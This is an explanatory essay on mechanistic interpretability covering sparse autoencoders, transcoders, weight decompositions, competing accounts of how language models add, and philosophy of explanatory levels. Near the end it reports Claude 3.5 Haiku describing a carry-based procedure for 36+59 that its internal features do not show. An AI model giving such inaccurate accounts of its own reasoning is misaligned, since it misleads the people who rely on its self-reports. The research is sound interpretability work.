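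It may be better to combine several criteria with different weaknesses, as Vilas and colleagues recommend, and to use findings at one level to constrain the search at others. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech, for example, but understood the role of each area better once they had hypotheses about the computational steps. In the work on group multiplication, the criteria complemented each other. A failed intervention would have been strong evidence against an explanation, but success was only weak evidence for it. The reverse was true of compact proofs, and the frequency with which networks learn each representation provided a further check. Together, these criteria were enough to improve on both of the original accounts, although more than one explanation could still pass every test.

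We could also stop expecting a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control a network. They compare it to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that make the same predictions even though they appear to describe the world in different terms. In the Lagrangian formulation, physicists use positions and velocities and find the path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, while in the Hamiltonian formulation they use positions and momenta and calculate how these change from moment to moment.

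The comparison with physics suits the copying network, whose two descriptions differ by a rotation, but not counting ones and comparing pairs, which predict different results when we overwrite a hidden unit. Physicists can translate between their two formulations and use whichever is more convenient. We can't do the same with two explanations that agree only on the tests tried so far. If they locate a behaviour in different units, for instance, an engineer who wants to disable it by removing one of those units needs to know whether the other will still produce it.

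## Choosing the parts: neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights

An engineer can remove a part only after identifying it. The level of description determines both what counts as a part and how much detail to give. The pair-comparison network has eight hidden parts at the level of units, and two, a and b, at the level of features. For a language model, nobody knows the right list of parts in advance. Single units, often called neurons, make poor parts because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train auxiliary models to find the parts automatically.

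Each of these methods has its own standard of faithfulness. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce a layer's activations. A transcoder has to reproduce a layer's output from its input, and the pieces of a parameter decomposition have to add up to the network's weights. A set of parts can meet one of these standards and still mislead people about how the network works.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

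f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ is often ReLU. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty for having many nonzero entries in f. Researchers call these entries latents and the full set a dictionary. Each latent has a direction in activation space, and x̂ is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions. People interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it and giving it a label.

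Different dictionaries can meet this standard even for the first hidden layer of the pair-comparison network, which has nine possible states when the inputs are zeros and ones. A dictionary with one latent per unit reconstructs all nine exactly, with an average of one latent active. A dictionary with eight latents, one for each state except all zeros, is also exact, with an average of only 0.75 active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, although its latent for the state (1,0,0,1) merges two comparisons that the network makes separately.

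In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of problem in GPT-2 by asking whether SAEs find a canonical set of parts, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of latents that can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a latent's direction was unlike any in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. The second-smallest SAE had 657 such latents out of 1,536, including one for the phrase "make sure".

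Some of the other latents in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions of a latent in a smaller one, which researchers call feature splitting. Others combined several latents from a smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate such combinations with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each pairing, such as "blue square", so it can represent each object with one active latent instead of two.

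To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may leave out some of what the Einstein latent represents.

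Dictionaries also vary when their size stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one across the two SAEs to maximize similarity, once using the weights that read the activations and once using the weights that write the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

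Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. When nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. In a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the shared fraction was 30%. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so a sensible label for a latent is little evidence that another run would find it. SAEs with ReLU and a standard sparsity penalty had more latents in common across runs than those that keep a fixed number of latents active.

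Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that SAEs learn the same latents either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million activation vectors with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The smaller training sets were often enough to reconstruct activations nearly as well as the reference. But by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B shared only 2.2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million vectors, and 28.9% after 50 million. In two of the paper's three printed examples of matched pairs, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, runs that began from different weights might agree even less.

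### How much of the variation matters

The unshared latents may matter less than we might expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have weak individual effects and fall within regions of activation space that do reappear. Different runs may therefore produce different axes for the same region, as the two descriptions of the copying network used different axes for the same plane. A claim about the region could then be reliable even if a claim about one latent in it isn't.

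Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique set of basic features may exist. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K atomic features, each with its own direction and strength. If the strengths vary freely in every combination, and the directions are different enough to tell apart, no dictionary can describe every vector exactly using fewer than K latents at a time. To describe them all exactly, a dictionary with fewer latents than there are atomic features must sometimes use at least 2K at a time.

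The theorem doesn't exclude the nine combined latents in the blue-square example, where one is active at a time, because blue and square are either present or absent there. If an object could be faintly blue and very square, or the reverse, a single direction for "blue square" couldn't represent every mixture. The theorem doesn't exclude the pair-comparison network's eight-latent dictionary either, because the network's states are also all-or-nothing on zeros and ones. Whether the theorem applies to a language model depends on how the model's features vary, which is an empirical question.

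Peng and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, larger SAEs should recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further, which the theory predicts but the usual account of splitting does not. Between 26% and 59% of latents also matched across SAEs trained on different kinds of data.

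These results are good evidence for a stable core of latents, but they don't refute the earlier findings. The latents that persisted from the 4,000-latent dictionaries would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionaries, so the rest could still vary widely. Embedding models' outputs may also be tidier than the hidden layers that Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose studied. And even a perfectly reproducible latent describes what a layer contains without showing what later layers do with it.

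### Transcoders and replacement models

A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders trained on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters performed at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Transcoders make circuits easier to trace because their latents replace the layer's own nonlinear units.

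Switching from SAEs to transcoders is a bigger change than it looks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, points out that researchers go from modelling what a layer represents to modelling what it computes. An awkward set of SAE latents can make a layer hard to understand but still describes what its activations contain, whereas a transcoder can reproduce the layer's outputs by a different method from the one the layer uses.

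In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to build a substitute for a whole language model. They replaced the model's MLP layers, the blocks of units between its attention layers, with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a small 18-layer model, their largest replacement had 10 million latents, and its next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence.

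To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement match the original model exactly. They copy the original's attention patterns and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. This match is no evidence that the latents are right, because the error terms would produce it even if every latent were wrong. The error terms are also unexplained, since they affect later latents but have no inputs in the explanation. When one prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal.

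They therefore use another standard, which they call mechanistic faithfulness: they disturb the replacement and the original in corresponding ways and check whether the effects agree. This resembles causal abstraction, but it measures a degree of agreement and covers disturbances around one prompt. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but the directions of their effects were, if anything, slightly less faithful.

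The cross-layer design can also hide steps that the original model takes. On a prompt about capitals, transcoders trained one layer at a time showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer transcoder showed one early step. Such shortcuts make explanations easier to read, but if the reinforcement happens in the original model, the shorter explanation omits it.

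Training rewards the transcoder for taking these shortcuts. The sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes. If an active latent starts writing equally strongly to a second layer, this length rises by about 41% (a factor of √2), whereas activating another equally strong latent in the second layer would double the penalty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this in a small network with a known circuit, where the transcoder replaces a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

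In an extreme case, a replacement for the pair-comparison network could have a separate latent for each of the sixteen inputs, which writes the correct values into both hidden layers. Every activation and answer would then be correct, with only one latent active at a time. But the replacement would respond differently to the first test of B1, which overwrote two hidden activations on the input (1,0,0,1) and changed the network's answer from yes to no. The replacement would still answer yes, because the latent has already set the second hidden layer.

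### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah's toy model shows that even a transcoder for a single layer can go wrong. The layer replaces each number in its input with its absolute value, using two units per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

The training inputs are mostly zeros, with a few random numbers between −1 and 1. When Olah trains a transcoder on them, it finds almost exactly these units. Olah then makes one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. The layer stays the same and has no special treatment of p. But when p makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder learns a latent that responds to p as a whole and outputs all of p:

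p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The sparsity penalty causes this, because handling p correctly takes three active latents, one for each 1, while the memorizing latent handles p alone. The latents for the first three numbers also shift so that they stay off when the input is p.

For example, let λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the sum p·x is 3, so the memorizing latent is 1 and the first three outputs are correctly (1,1,1). Suppose the latent for x1 has shifted to ReLU(x1 − ½x2 − ½x3), and the other two have shifted in the same way. All three latents are then 0 on p, and each still gives the right answer when its own input is 1 and the other two are 0.

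If x1 changes from 1 to 0, the layer's output becomes (0,1,1), because each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, the memorizing latent turns off, and the shifted latents for x2 and x3 each give only ½, so the output is (0,½,½). The transcoder therefore wrongly implies that x1 affects the second and third outputs, an error that comparing outputs on p would not reveal.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to also match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, this removed the memorizing latent, although the other latents remained slightly shifted. A perfect match may be the wrong goal in real models, because a unit that helps represent several features can create small, irrelevant entries in the table. Olah presents all of this as preliminary, but real training data also contains plenty of repeated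 text. A memorizing latent would be correct if the original model had memorized the same text, so finding one doesn't by itself show that the transcoder is unfaithful.

### Splitting up the weights

Another approach is to take apart the weights, which carry out the computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of components. They call a decomposition faithful if the components add up to the original weights, and measure any mismatch by the average squared difference. They note that this is stricter than behavioural faithfulness.

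But it constrains only the whole sum, which we can split in endless ways. In the pair-comparison network's matrix W1, each row holds the weights leaving one input. The natural split follows the pairs, with rows 1 and 2 in one component and rows 3 and 4 in the other. Suppose someone instead groups rows 1 and 3 under the label "compares x1 with x3" and rows 2 and 4 under "compares x2 with x4". These components also add up to W1 exactly, but their labels describe the comparison across pairs, which interventions on the hidden layer have already refuted.

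Removing a component doesn't reveal that the label is false. If we delete rows 1 and 3 and run all sixteen inputs, the answer stays the same exactly when x1 = x3, as we would expect if the label were true. This happens because the right answer on zeros and ones depends only on whether the number of ones is even, and deleting those rows has the same effect as setting x1 and x3 to 0.

Components can add up to the network's weights and still be a poor set of parts. Braun and colleagues give the example of a list of single neurons with their weights, which would be perfectly accurate. They therefore also require that the network need as few components as possible on each input and that each component be simple, which roughly means that it spans few layers and few independent directions. Simplicity favours the natural split of W1, because the two rows in each natural component are multiples of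 each other, while those in the false components are not. In some experiments they also require the selected components to reproduce hidden activations, because otherwise the components might give the right outputs by a different computation from the network's.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) keep the same definition of faithfulness but test the components more severely. They split each matrix into rank-one pieces, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. An extra function estimates each piece's importance on each input as a number g from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply every piece by a random number between g and 1 and require the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes g towards 0. A piece therefore counts as unimportant on an input only if removing any fraction of it leaves the output unchanged.

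This idea shows that the false split is wrong. On the input (1,1,1,0), x1 equals x3, and deleting rows 1 and 3 leaves the answer at no. But halving those rows makes both distances 0.5 and changes the answer to yes. The natural component for the first pair passes the same test on this input, because x1 equals x2 and any fraction of their difference is 0.

Both methods recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks. Bushnaq and colleagues' method also worked on toy networks where the earlier one had failed, but it finds pieces within single matrices, which someone then has to group into larger mechanisms. The right groups were obvious in the toy networks, but they won't be in a language model.

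Even after we find the right component, we still have to label it correctly. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. A decomposition of the weights can identify the machinery that produces a vehicle. But we can't determine whether that vehicle represents "these two numbers are equal" by adding up the parts of the decomposition, because the sum is the same whatever we call them.

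### Passing one standard and failing another

An explanation can meet any one of these standards and fail another. We can show this with the examples so far and a variant of the pair-comparison network, in which we double the weights into one hidden unit and halve the weights out of it. That unit's activation doubles, but the rest of the computation is unchanged.

| Explanation | Reproduces activations | Predicts the effects of interventions | Adds up to the weights |
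|---|---|---|---|
| Olah's memorizing transcoder | Closely, on its training data | No | No |
| One latent for each of the sixteen inputs | Yes | No | No |
| W1 split into "x1 with x3" and "x2 with x4" | Yes, with both components | Not if we trust the labels | Yes |
| Copy with one unit rescaled | Yes, after we undo the rescaling | Yes, after we undo the rescaling | No |

The last row suggests that the weight standard can be too strict as well as too lenient. It rejects a copy that computes everything in the same way, and it doesn't apply to a high-level algorithm, which has no weights to add up. The intervention standard gives sensible results for all four rows, but those results depend on which interventions we try. For example, the false split of W1 passed when we deleted a whole component but failed when we deleted half of it.

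Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition, and propose judging decompositions by how well they support prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a given purpose. This is a reasonable way to choose between one latent for Einstein and several for scientists, Germany and fame, since someone tracking mentions of a person may want different parts from someone studying nationality. But whether x1 affects the second output of Olah's layer doesn't depend on the purpose, and a transcoder that implies x1 affects that output is wrong for anyone who relies on that prediction.

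## Whether explanations at different levels can contradict each other

A claim about a circuit can contradict a claim about an algorithm even when they have no words in common. For example, the claim that the first two hidden units of the pair-comparison network have no effect on its answer contradicts the claim that the network compares pairs and holds its first result, B1, in those units. The first test of B1 overwrote those units. If the circuit claim were true, the answer would have stayed the same, but it changed, as the algorithm claim predicts.

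This suggests that two explanations conflict only if they predict different results after we translate both into claims about the same states, inputs and interventions. Otherwise they differ in vocabulary or scope. For zeros and ones, "a is 0" and "B1 is 1" state the same fact in different vocabulary. The weights and the algorithm differ in scope, because the weights determine what happens when we change a unit in the second hidden layer and the algorithm doesn't specify this.

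Whether two explanations contradict each other can depend on which inputs they are meant to cover. The pair-comparison algorithm conflicts with the weights if we claim it for all numbers, but not if we claim it only for zeros and ones. Explanations that don't conflict can still both be wrong.

### When the translation is in dispute

Testing whether explanations at two levels contradict each other requires a map from one level to the other, and there may be no map that proponents of both explanations accept. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that if every map were allowed, explanations with the same outputs would hardly ever conflict. The proponents therefore have to agree on which maps are allowed before anyone runs the experiment.

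Even a simple phrase like "the ones digit" can be hard to translate into a description of a network's activations. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied three-digit addition in Llama 3 8B and looked for directions in activation space that correspond to the digits of the answer. Subtracting the direction for the current digit and adding the direction for another can change that digit in the model's output. But a ones-digit direction learned from problems with one combination of tens digits usually failed on problems with another. It mostly worked again after a rotation, also estimated from data. Random rotations and rotations meant for other combinations didn't help, so we can test this translation. A researcher who tried only the unrotated direction might wrongly reject an explanation that mentions the ones digit.

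People can also disagree about what an explanation claims. A "bag of heuristics" account explains a model's behaviour as the combined effect of many simple rules of thumb. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) treats such an account as a high-level description in the sense of causal abstraction, and acknowledges that its methods don't uniquely identify the model's mechanism. A second description of the same model could therefore also be accurate. Others use the phrase to deny that the model has an algorithm at all, which is much harder to reconcile with a second description. Until someone specifies which they mean, we can't tell whether their account conflicts or agrees with another.

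### Three explanations of how language models add

Addition is a good test case because researchers have explained it at several levels and disagree about what they found. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into evidence that models use an algorithm and an "opposing view" that their correct answers come from a bag of heuristics.

The heuristic view comes mainly from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which examined single neurons. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron is highly active on subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. On 226 − 68, several of these neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust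 algorithm nor memorized sums.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a model's representation of each number from 0 to 99 by the number's size and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call the resulting shape a helix. They propose that the model copies the helices for a and b to the last position in the text, rotates them into a helix for a + b, and reads the answer from that. This procedure, called the Clock, was already known from small networks trained on modular addition.

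The third explanation, by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it as two pathways, one for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. On 36 + 59, the first combines "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The second combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5", and together the two pathways select 95.

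| Explanation | Models | Method | Share explained | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Swapping and removing activations, then sorting neurons by the problems they respond to | In Llama 3 8B, the circuit accounts for 96% of performance, and 91% of its top neurons fit a heuristic | Single neurons within a circuit |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Fitting helices to activations and substituting the fitted values | In GPT-J, formulas for the neurons' inputs give about 75% of the performance of the real values | Features, plus a proposed algorithm |
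| Two paths (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer transcoders, checked by suppressing features | The largest transcoder has a reconstruction error of 21.7%, a figure not specific to addition | Features linked into a circuit |

These percentages measure different things. The 96% concerns which parts of the model matter, and it would be the same even if every label on the neurons were wrong. Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels separately by removing all the neurons assigned to one heuristic. Accuracy on problems covered by that heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and usually fell less on other problems.

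The 75% figure tests only the description of the neurons' inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation itself, the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. The Pizza procedure shows that small networks can produce the circle for a sum in more than one way. So the evidence that these models represent sums on a helix is stronger than the evidence that they compute them by rotation.

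### Heuristics and circles

The first two explanations both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they could conflict about the same model, but they often seem to describe the same neurons in different terms. A neuron that responds to even numbers repeats its response every 2 numbers, and one that responds to sums ending in 5 repeats it every 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the important neurons in GPT-J, the most common periods in their inputs were 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same periods as the helix.

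Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied neurons and circles together in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that respond periodically to the sum. Each responds with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 and writes to a circle with the same period. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

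One of the 28 neurons responds when both numbers are even, which looks like a typical heuristic. But neurons with the same period also work together. Each contributes an arrow on a shared circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the right answer. For 18 + 4, the arrows from the neurons with period 10 add up to one that points to 2, because 22 ends in 2. The neuron-level and feature-level descriptions are therefore compatible in this model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from these studies that the single label "addition" covers several interacting computations.

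Feucht and colleagues' results are also relevant to the missing rotation step. The Clock procedure requires a multiplication, and each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take each reading from a different number. On plain addition, however, both readings depend on both numbers in all 28. The neurons could therefore do the required multiplication, but this doesn't show that they follow the Clock's formulas.

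The two explanations conflict over how the neurons combine. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages in GPT-J, where MLP layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum and layers 19–27 mostly read it. To test this, we could replace only the sum's helix after layer 18 with the helix for another sum, leaving all other information about a and b intact. If the later layers only read the sum, the answer should change to match. If many later neurons apply heuristics to a and b directly, they should keep supporting the old answer.

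Feucht and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They could steer the model towards a chosen sum, but to do so they made the circles ten times their normal size. They suggest that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. This favours a mixture of the two accounts in Llama, although imprecise estimates of the circles could also explain the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise found that the sum's helix mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama likely uses modified procedures.

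### Adding months without the circle of months

A true claim about a network's features can suggest a false one about its algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle of twelve, which suggests that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by moving six places around that circle. It could instead add 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then convert 14 into February.

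Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the part of the state that carries the result from the month question into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had moved around the circle of months, the copied state should distinguish February from other months but not 14 from 2. If it had added, the output should be 14. Across many such questions, the model gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high (such as 114), which were surprisingly common. It never gave a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but led to different numbers.

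Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the position of the month's name throughout the model. At the last position, where the model combines the two numbers in layer 18, they could not reliably find the circle until layers 22–25. Inferring the algorithm from the shape of the representation would therefore have given the wrong answer.

### Rough size or separate digits

The two paths in Haiku fit the helix fairly well. The circle of ten gives the last digit, while the circle of a hundred and the size component give the approximate size. On the circle of a hundred, 92 and 95 are about 11 degrees apart, so a small error there does little harm if the circle of ten is accurate. But some features in Haiku don't repeat at regular intervals, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. If removing the helix from Haiku's activations left these features and many correct answers intact,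 the helix would be an incomplete explanation of Haiku, even if it were complete for GPT-J.

The kinds of pattern that Nikankin and colleagues found include rough sizes and last digits, so the two paths are compatible with heuristics. In Haiku, however, the heuristics form a sequence. Suppressing the "ends in 6" feature also suppresses the feature for adding 6 and 9, and then the feature for sums ending in 5.

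There is a mathematical reason for the intermediate step. Suppose a unit adds a number that depends on a to one that depends on b, and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the four totals satisfy

total(1,4) + total(2,3) = total(1,3) + total(2,4).

Transcoder latents can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, but Llama's neurons can, because they multiply two totals. The accounts of Haiku and Llama could therefore differ because of the method or the architecture, without either account being wrong.

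Baeumel and colleagues' own explanation, that separate groups of neurons produce the ones, tens and hundreds digits, is a clearer rival to the rough-size path. They swapped the activations of one group between problems with no carries. For example, putting the ones-digit neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 gave 573. Such swaps changed only the intended digit in 33% to 68.5% of addition problems in Llama 3 8B, depending on the digit, and in 15% to 33.5% in Llama 3 70B. The groups are also large, together containing an average of 60% of the neurons in each MLP layer they studied in the 8B model. This is decent evidence that these models handle the digits separately, but it leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

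If Haiku had only a single estimate of size above the last digit, it would have no separate parts for tens and hundreds. The single-estimate account and the separate-digits account would then conflict if both were about the same model. So far nobody has to choose between them, because they concern different models and the rough size is close to the tens digit on two-digit problems.

Addition problems with carries would better distinguish the two explanations. On 36 + 59, we could change the model's states for the last digits from 6 and 9 to 1 and 2, without changing its states for the rough sizes. If the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones, the answer should be 83, because 1 + 2 produces no carry and 3 + 5 is 8. If the model combines a rough size with a last digit, the answer should be 93, the number near 95 that ends in 3. To learn which explanation fits a particular model, researchers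 would have to run this test on that model.

GPT-J's mistakes are weak evidence about whether it carries. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly ten. If the model were forgetting to carry, answers that are ten too low should occur mainly when the ones digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind and attribute the errors to the step that reads the answer from the helix. Other models may still represent carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which covers sums of several numbers, reports that hidden states cluster by the digit of the answer and, within each cluster, by the carry from the column to the right. This shows that the hidden states contain information about carries, but not that the model uses it.

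### The model's account of its own addition

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the one-word answer and found the same features as before, for rough sizes and last digits.

The reply is correct about the function, because the model did add the two numbers and the school method it described gives the right sum for any pair. It is mostly wrong about the procedure. A feature does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but the researchers found no features that perform the carry or add the 3 and the 5 separately.

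The interventions on Haiku support this, but not equally. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, the answer changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. The unchanged tens digit does not show that the size path is separate, because 9 + 9 also produces a carry, so the school method would give 98 too. A more informative result is that suppressing the last-digit features left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. If the tens depended on a carry from the ones, we would expect the size estimate to change as well.

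Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add by a different process. The reply is unfaithful as an explanation of an answer the model gave in a single step. It might be faithful if the model wrote out the ones, the carry and the tens before answering, because later steps could then depend on what it had written.

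A model can also give a wrong answer after a correct intermediate step. Llama 3.1 8B gets many questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's state from month questions it had answered incorrectly into ordinary addition problems, it gave the month question's correct sum (30 in the October example) in 63% of cases. The explanation "the model adds the numbers correctly" was therefore often true of an intermediate step even though the model named the wrong month.

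## Whether one level has priority

Explanations at several levels can be correct about the same network. Some philosophers and researchers still think that one level is the real one and that a description at any other level is at best a convenient substitute. They disagree about which level that is. Others deny that any level has priority.

### The case for the lowest level

The weights and the input together fix every activation and output. One could conclude that only a description of the weights and activations is strictly faithful. Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument, from *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), is a more precise version of this reasoning, applied to the mind. If a decision to raise your arm is not identical to a brain state, and a brain state is already enough to raise the arm, the decision seems to contribute nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental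 Causation* points out that mental states that had no effect on behaviour couldn't explain what people do.

We can apply the argument to the pair-comparison network on the input (1,0,0,0), where the answer is no:

1. The activations of the first hidden layer are enough, given the weights, to produce the answer.
2. The state "B1 = 0" is not identical to the activations (1,0) in the first two units, because (0,1) would also make B1 equal to 0.
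3. An effect with a sufficient cause has no other cause at that time, unless two independent causes coincide, as when two bullets hit a victim at once.
4. B1 and the activations are not independent causes of this kind.
5. So "B1 = 0" did not cause the answer, and an explanation that says it did is false.

Premise 3 is plausible only for causes that could compete. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) draws a distinction that is useful here, though it does so for another purpose. A wet road and an angry driver can both contribute to a crash, and either can occur without the other. A car's exact speed and the fact that it is going faster than 30 mph are not separate in this way, since a car can't travel at 50 mph without exceeding 30. B1 and the first two units are like the two descriptions of the car's speed, because B1 is only a way of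 reading those units. Kim himself accepted something similar when he held that each instance of a state defined by its causal role has the causal powers of the physical state that fills the role. On that view, "B1 = 0" caused the answer on this occasion because (1,0) did.

The argument would also apply below the level of the weights. Activations are numbers, and different chips can store the same number in physically different ways, so by the same reasoning the voltages in a chip would exclude the activations as causes. If the argument worked, it would make a list of weights unfaithful too. Ned Block raised this kind of objection to Kim in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003).

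A more modest case for the lowest level comes from the interventionist account of explanation, on which a good explanation lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Franklin-Hall points out that, by this standard, an explanation that opens a black box is always better than one that leaves it closed, because it lets us answer all the same questions and more. For example, the weights let us work out the effect of overwriting a unit in the second hidden layer, but the pair-comparison algorithm does not.

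In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) replies that an explanation must show how the outcome depends on its causes, and that being able to derive this in principle isn't enough. Richard Feynman helped create quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons behave, but said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for explaining it, although the explanation was presumably implicit in physics that Feynman already knew.

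Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about networks. Every run of a network has what they call a straightforward explanation, the complete record of the calculation, which formally proves that this input leads to this output. This explanation is rarely illuminating. For the pair-comparison network, it contains thirty-six multiplications, and nothing in the record for (1,0,0,0) shows that swapping x1 and x2 would leave the answer unchanged.

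This reply is stronger for a language model than for the pair-comparison network, where anyone can work out the effect of such a swap in a few minutes. It also concerns understanding rather than faithfulness, so someone could agree that the weights explain little and still call them the most faithful description. But the weights are only a more complete description. Although the pair-comparison algorithm doesn't cover some interventions, it is no less faithful on those it does cover.

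### One ideal explanation for each network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for a privileged explanation above the level of the weights. They think that a network acquires internal structure as it learns to handle new inputs. They define its "ur-explanation" as the idealised explanation, in terms of that structure, of how the network behaves over a given distribution of inputs. Any other explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. If each network has exactly one ur-explanation, then one description of the network is the right one, even if nobody has found it.

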